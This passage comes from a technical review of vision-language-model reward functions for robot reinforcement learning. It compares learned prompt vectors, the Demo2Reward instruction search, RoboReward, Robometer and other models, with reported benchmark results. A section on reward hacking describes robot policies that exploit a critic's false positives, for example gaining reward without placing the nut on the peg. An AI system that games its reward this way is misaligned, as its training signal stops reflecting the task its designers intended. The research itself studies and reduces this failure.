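where w is the current text embedding. If a word points in nearly the same direction as the prompt, the two terms almost cancel, because adding it hardly turns the vector. A less related word that happens to match the images can have more effect. This is only a rough guide, since CoOp adjusts context vectors and not the amounts of individual words.

Many words in the dictionary have similar embeddings, so different lists of words can rebuild the same prompt almost equally well. The presence of "baseman" on a list therefore may not mean that the prompt represents baseball players. Kamiya and colleagues warn that some of the turnover in words may come from this instability and not from CoOp. The dictionary also has few words suited to satellite images, which may exaggerate the change for crop land.

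Rebuilding the learned embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98 took a list of about 450 words, which the researchers acknowledge is not a concise explanation. They did not test how much of the embedding the top ten words capture, or whether removing a word changes the model's predictions. Datasets whose word lists changed more tended to gain more accuracy (a correlation of 0.64), but with only 11 datasets, the satellite images alone could account for much of that correlation.

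An irrelevant direction in the embedding may not harm a classifier of satellite photos, because the test images hardly vary along it. An agent's images might vary along it, in which case the direction could do harm. A word list could suggest which images to test, but the tests would still be necessary.

### A readable sentence can mislead too

A reader can learn from a written task description what its author wanted, but not what the model rewards. Robometer hardly distinguishes one named drawer from another, and a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, has the same problem. Luo and colleagues found that when the instruction was "open the top drawer", RoboReward-8B gave a higher average score to attempts that opened the middle drawer (4.91 out of 5) than to attempts that opened the top one (4.83).

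Even when a readable prompt works well, its meaning may not be the reason. CLIP's accuracy can improve when GPT-3 describes each class, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and the image's similarity is averaged over several descriptions. This method looks easy to interpret, because a user can see which descriptions matched. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim et al., 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57%, against 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 57.34% with the class name in a standard template. Most of the benefit apparently came from averaging many prompts. Meaning also helped, since adding a broad category such as "food" to the random words raised accuracy to 59.47%, and including GPT-3's descriptions as well raised it to 60.21%.

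Testing whether a reward uses its instruction requires changing the instruction and comparing the scores. *TOPReward* points out that a score can rise steadily through a successful video without depending on the text at all. On 150 successful robot videos, TOPReward's average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. This test is fairly easy, since even Robometer can tell a drawer task from a cup task. Naming a different drawer is a harder test and closer to the mistakes that robots make. Such tests also work for a learned shared context, because the task name can still be changed, but not for a single free embedding, which has no task name.

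A readable instruction also has uses outside the reward model. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each simulated attempt, returning any object the instruction didn't name to its original position, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Robometer then scored the altered images. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, while training on the ordinary scores raised them by 10.2 and 10.9. The correction needs no labels, but it does require knowing which objects the task involves. Those objects can be identified from a written instruction or from a task name that follows a shared context. With a free text embedding, someone would have to specify them separately.

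## Methods that keep a written instruction

Someone with a few demonstrations of a task can use them to choose a better instruction instead of fitting vectors, which keeps the prompt readable. A developer can also train the reward model on many tasks, so that the user only has to write the instruction.

### A search over sentences

Demo2Reward, a search method by Gumbsch and colleagues, uses two VLMs without changing their weights. The first, the critic, takes an attempt as input and outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. This output later becomes the agent's reward. The second, the meta-critic, rewrites the critic's instruction.

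The search needs 3 to 10 successful demonstrations, labelled at every time step. Three demonstrations of 100 steps give 300 clips, one ending at each step, although neighbouring clips are almost identical. The search then goes through the following steps 100 times:

1. The program shows the meta-critic one labelled demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the critic misjudged.
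2. The meta-critic explains the mistakes in three to five sentences and writes a new instruction. Its own prompt tells it to define success by what is visible, to list the cues that count and to say what the critic should ignore.
3. The critic judges all the clips again with the new instruction, looking at about five frames from each.
4. The program keeps the new instruction if its score is higher than the current one's.

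The score combines the true negative rate (TNR) and the true positive rate (TPR). The TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the critic classifies as unfinished, which equals 1 minus the false positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of finished clips that it classifies as finished.

score = TNR + 0.01 · TPR

The highest possible score is 1.01. One percentage point of TNR counts as much as 100 points of TPR, because Gumbsch and colleagues consider false positives much more harmful than missed successes.

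With this weighting, an instruction that makes the critic answer 0 every time scores 1.00, the same as one that recognises every success but wrongly rewards 1% of unfinished clips. Once the search has found an instruction that never gives a reward, it seldom moves away from it, because a rewrite that recognises half of the successes gains only 0.005, and a false positive rate of 0.5% cancels that gain.

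The remedy is to run the whole search ten times and keep the best instruction. Five runs use a small version of the open model Qwen3-VL as the meta-critic and five use a larger one, with settings that encourage varied rewrites. Each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours on one graphics processor, and the runs can happen in parallel. Training an agent afterwards takes no longer than with the original instruction.

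SENSEI (2025), an earlier method that two of the same researchers worked on, also used prompts written by a VLM. Gumbsch and colleagues report that a VLM that had seen screenshots of the environment wrote prompts that gave better rewards for exploration than prompts designed by people. The agent had no particular task, so the result doesn't show whether generated prompts are better for recognising a finished task.

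### How the original instruction led to reward hacking

Gumbsch and colleagues tested how an untuned instruction affects an agent by training a simulated robot to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. The critic used the standard task description, and its answer at each time step was the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs.

The critic's error rates help explain this. The table gives them in percent for four tasks, before and after the search, measured on the demonstrations the search used.

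| Task | False positives | True positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place a can in its container | 26.1 → 0 | 100 → 68.8 |
| Place a nut onto a peg | 5.3 → 0 | 0.6 → 14.9 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 → 0 | 0 → 41.3 |
| Fit a square nut onto a square peg | 1.4 → 0 | 33.3 → 6.7 |

With the original instruction for the first nut task, the critic was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished attempt as a finished one. Suppose the reward comes at the end of an attempt and the agent succeeds with probability s. If the error rates stayed fixed, its average reward would be

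FPR + s · (TPR − FPR)

For the nut, TPR − FPR was about −5 percentage points, so an agent that succeeded more often would have received less reward. The new instruction raised the difference to about +15 points.

For the can, the same formula favours the original instruction, since the difference fell from 73.9 to 68.8 points with the new one. Yet agents trained with the new instruction did better. The formula fails here because error rates don't stay fixed during training. With the original instruction, the critic often reported success while the robot was still picking up the can, and an agent can learn to reach that state every time. A missed success slows learning by withholding an earned reward, but it gives the agent nothing to exploit.

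Still, a weight of 0.01 is extreme. On the square nut, the instruction selected by the search eliminated a false positive rate of 1.4% but lost four-fifths of the true positives, and its score of 1.0007 is barely above the score for never giving a reward. Agents nevertheless learned better with this instruction than with the original, possibly because they received rewards only at the end of an episode. The new instruction requires the gripper to have let go of the nut, which is more likely by then than in a clip that ends just after the nut goes on.

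### Policies trained with the new instructions

In the main experiments, the agents received the reward once per episode, so the critic had to judge only one video for each. The agents also learned directly from the demonstrations, so the instruction was not their only guide to the task. One training method, IBRL, begins with a policy that imitates the demonstrations, and the other, RLPD, draws half of every training batch from them.

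Gumbsch and colleagues trained IBRL agents on four Meta-World tasks, with ten runs per task. The tasks were hard enough that success rates peaked at 60% to 80% even with the true reward. With the original instructions, agents occasionally solved some tasks but stayed far below that level. The new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%, and when pushing a mug under a coffee machine, agents did almost as well as with the true reward.

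Three other VLM-based rewards did worse. Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives a VLM a labelled demonstration and has it estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame of a new attempt. It had some success. RoboCLIP compares the embedding of the agent's video with that of a demonstration, and agents trained with it learned almost nothing. Agents trained with RoboReward also learned almost nothing. Changing the scale of its scores didn't help, and the researchers suspect that what it learned from real robots doesn't transfer well to their simulator.

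On two of the tasks, the researchers changed the critic's setup instead of the wording of its instruction. They tried a larger VLM, more frames, only the final frame, written reasoning before the answer, and a demonstration included in the prompt. None of these changes clearly improved the trained policies, and most made them worse. For this VLM, a demonstration was more useful for choosing the instruction's wording than as an example in the prompt.

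The new instructions also helped on the can and square-nut tasks in another simulator, RoboMimic. They did at least as well as the original ones with RLPD on two Meta-World tasks.

On a real robot, the task was to put a lid on a pot, and the search used ten demonstrations. After about 100 practice episodes, the policy succeeded about as often as one trained with a hand-programmed test of the gripper's position, and its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. This is encouraging, but it comes from three runs on a single task.

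### The red stick

The instructions found by search are readable, but some contain false descriptions. In the stick-pulling task, the winning instruction calls the blue stick a "red stick". Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to visual artefacts where the gripper holds the stick, and argue that the description suits how the VLM perceives the scene. That is plausible, but they report no test of the same instruction with "blue" in place of "red". The improvement might instead come entirely from the instruction's several sensible conditions, such as the box being close to a green ball.

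In three searches for the box-closing task, the meta-critic produced three different instructions. Two of them require the box to be lifted off the table, which is not part of closing a box. The VLM may have mistaken the cover, which the gripper holds, for the box. Policies trained with these two instructions reached success rates similar to those of policies trained with the third, which describes the task correctly.

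For the coffee mug, the winning instruction requires a small green dot near the machine's spout. The dot is probably the simulator's marker for the goal. A real kitchen has no such dot, so a critic that followed the instruction there would never give a reward.

A person who reads these instructions can spot the green dot before moving the reward to a real robot, but couldn't see the same dependence by reading a learned vector. Reading doesn't reveal which false statements matter, however. Correcting "red" to "blue" could make the critic better or worse, so any edit needs a new test on the labelled clips, which takes one round of judging and no training.

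Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the search could overfit to its few demonstrations if visual conditions change before the agent trains. They suggest using demonstrations from several cameras, or penalising instructions that depart too far from the original. This penalty resembles the one in KgCoOp for moving away from the written prompt.

Ten runs of 100 steps produce at most 1,000 new instructions, while a CoOp prompt has thousands of adjustable numbers, so the search is less able to memorise its examples. It can still memorise some of them, because the meta-critic looks at the examples and can write their accidental details into the instruction. Successful demonstrations also don't test the critic on mistakes such as dropping an object.

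### RoboReward: teaching a model to read the instruction

A reward model trained across tasks needs no separate search for each new task. *RoboReward* fine-tunes Qwen3-VL to score videos of whole attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete), keeping the vision encoder frozen. The training set has 45,072 scored videos from many kinds of robot. Most are successful demonstrations or artificial failures made from them. Others show runs of real policies, which people scored for progress.

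No task description appears in both the training and test sets, so the test measures how well the model handles new instructions. People checked all 2,831 test examples. The 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.89 for the same VLM before training and 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the general models tested.

This result depended on the artificial failures. *RoboReward* also reports a smaller model, whose average error was 0.85 points with the full training data and 1.45 without the artificial failures. The same VLM had an average error of 1.03 with no reward training, so training mostly on successes was worse than not training. However, the test set contains artificial failures made in the same way. On attempts by real policies, leaving the artificial failures out of training made no difference.

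In simulation, agents learned much faster from a trained VLM's progress scores than from its yes-or-no judgements. Demo2Reward gives only yes-or-no rewards, so a search that tuned an instruction for progress scores might do better.

### Robometer: comparing attempts

A program can label progress in a successful video by raising it steadily from 0 to 1, but progress in a failed video is harder to label. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid this difficulty by also training their model to predict which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. They used more than a million videos from 21 kinds of robot and from people. The pairs include a success and a failure at the same task, videos of two different tasks, and a video with a partly reversed copy of itself.

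Robometer also has learned vectors but uses them differently from CoOp. It inserts one after each video frame and another at the end of a pair of videos, and small networks predict the progress score and the preference from the VLM's outputs at those positions. The task description stays in ordinary words, and training updates the VLM as well as the vectors.

To test Robometer outside its training data, Liang and colleagues recorded 976 attempts at three institutions, in scenes that none of the compared models had seen. Three of the six robot types (counting human hands as one) were new to Robometer. They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, and the better version of RoboReward scored 0.50. When Robometer was trained on RoboReward's data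 instead of its own, it scored 0.55, so most of its advantage came from its larger dataset.

Comparisons mattered even more. A version trained only to predict progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. For all three versions, the correlation between score and time in successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. A reward model's scores can therefore track time almost perfectly in successful videos even when the model is poor at telling success from failure.

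Both models have also been used to train real robots. The table shows success rates in percent over 20 trials. The first two rows are from *RoboReward*, which used its larger model, and the last two are from Liang and colleagues, who used the smaller RoboReward model.

| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Robometer | Human reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5 | 50 | – | 75 |
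| Pull a drawer open | 10 | 80 | – | 90 |
| Put a bowl on the table | 20 | 55 | 85 | – |
| Put corn in a pot, then the lid on | 20 | 20 | 70 | – |

These policies improved without any new labels for the task, which has not yet been shown with a learned prompt. On the bowl task, training with Robometer took about 45 minutes. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

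Robometer has a similar weakness, since it hardly distinguishes one named drawer from another. This may be partly because its mismatched training examples pair an instruction with a video of another task from a huge dataset. The mismatch is usually obvious, so the model seldom has to attend to a word like "middle". Closer mismatches may not be enough, since Luo and colleagues found that RoboReward, which trained on instructions that were only slightly wrong, also confuses drawers.

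A user with more data can specialise such a model. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on a dataset of 11,000 successful and failed attempts. They used LoRA, which needs only one graphics processor, and raised the model's ranking score on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.79. The same fine-tuning of the original VLM gave 0.07, far below Robometer's score before fine-tuning.

### Newer models and conflicting tests

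Edited videos of successes lack collisions and dropped objects, so *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produced failures in a simulator, for example by shifting where the gripper closes or turning off collision avoidance. Its model trained on about 27,000 episodes, with a progress score for every frame.

On a real robot, DenseReward supplemented a signal that already marked completed tasks. Success rose from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket, in ten trials each. As with FuRL, a true success signal limited the harm that wrong scores could do, so these results don't show that DenseReward could train a robot without one.

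*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds one reference demonstration to the written instruction, because an instruction such as "Close the drawer" gives the goal but not how much credit a robot should get for touching the handle. The user picks a few frames from the demonstration, which can be a video of a human hand, and assigns each a percentage. The model then places every new frame on that scale. Changing the middle frame's value from 20% to 60% moved the model's score for that frame from 20.3% to 59.9% without retraining.

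Their test has 1,101 attempts at 90 tasks absent from training, and about 60% of the attempts failed. The table shows average agreement with the reference labels, which combines the ordering of frames with the judgement of the final outcome. It also shows the average error in progress, in percentage points, for this test and the one by Fang and colleagues.

| Model | Agreement, Yuheng test | Error, Yuheng test | Error, DenseReward test |
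| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | 75.7% | 9.8 | – |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 12.0 | – |
| Yuheng, 4 billion parameters | 73.3% | 11.3 | – |
| Robometer | 63.5% | 22.9 | 36.6 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 61.3% | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| DenseReward | 47.6% | 27.9 | 8.1 |

DenseReward is by far the best model in its own test but the worst of these six in the other. Its own test draws on the same four data sources as its training, and its creators may assign progress scores differently from other people. A user with a new task can't infer much from a single ranking, especially when the people who built the winning model also built the test. The same caution applies to Yuheng, because its training and test labels come from the same procedure.

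Liu and colleagues trained on only 16,321 attempts, about one sixty-fifth of Robometer's data. Their comparison suggests that the reference demonstration does not explain why so few were enough. With labels that rise steadily over time, the smaller Yuheng model reached 62.7% agreement, slightly below Robometer, which uses the same underlying VLM. Agreement rose to 73.3% when the labels described what the robot had achieved and the training data included failed attempts.

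GPT-6-Astra reached almost the same agreement as the larger Yuheng model without any reward training. It received the same instruction, reference frames and percentages. Its main disadvantage is the computation needed to run such a large model on every frame. These figures describe scores on recorded attempts, so they don't show which model would resist an agent that searches for the model's mistakes.

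Fine-tuning can also preserve some of what the original VLM knew. *RoboJev* (2026), a model with public weights that judges robot success, freezes the image encoder and trains the language part with LoRA. For some of its data, it also penalizes answers that drift from those of the original model.

### Compared with learned vectors

The table compares what a user needs for a new task under each kind of reward. "Learned vectors" covers both CoOp-style prompts and vectors fitted directly to a task.

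| | Searched sentence | Reward model trained across tasks | Learned vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data for a new task | 3 to 10 labelled demonstrations | none, or one demonstration for Yuheng | labelled frames, or none with a shared context |
| Data collected beforehand | none | about 16,000 to over a million attempts | none, or examples of other tasks for a shared context |
| Access to weights | not needed | needed by the developer | needed for training through the encoder |
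| What a person can read | the whole instruction | the whole instruction | the task name at most |
| Use with another model | possible, after a new test | the user can enter the same sentence | usually requires retraining |

Demo2Reward only needs the critic's answers, so it could in principle work with a commercial model whose weights are secret. However, with 300 clips, 100 steps and ten runs, the critic makes about 300,000 judgements for one task. Learning a prompt for a CLIP-like model takes much less computation per example, because the program can compute the image embeddings once and reuse them.

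In return, the search can optimise the false positive rate directly, because it only compares scores. The rate jumps when a clip crosses the boundary between success and failure and is flat otherwise, so gradient training cannot use it. Training a vector with the same priorities would require a smooth substitute, such as cross-entropy with a much larger weight on unfinished frames. That loss would have a similar trap, because a vector could do well on it by scoring everything low.

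The methods also differ in how easily their instructions can be reused. Someone who wants the robot to close a different drawer can immediately enter a new sentence into Robometer, though the model's output may not reflect the change. A searched sentence can be edited just as quickly, but its conditions come from demonstrations of the old task, so the user should check the new version against labelled clips or repeat the search. The sentence can also be tried with another VLM, but it may not work. "Red stick" worked with the critic used in the search, but a model that classifies the stick as blue might reject every success.

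No published experiment appears to have compared a sentence found by search with learned vectors as rewards for the same robot task, so it is still unknown which method makes the best use of ten demonstrations. In the object-detection experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, learned vectors beat the best automatic search for wording, which suggests that vectors can fit examples more closely. It is unclear whether that closer fit would hold up when an agent searches for errors in the reward.

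Both methods leave the VLM frozen, which limits what either can correct. When Liu and colleagues trained only the small network that reads out Yuheng's score, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 56.2% agreement, compared with 73.3% when they also trained the language part of the VLM. A better prompt might have recovered some of that difference, but it could not have changed the frozen weights.
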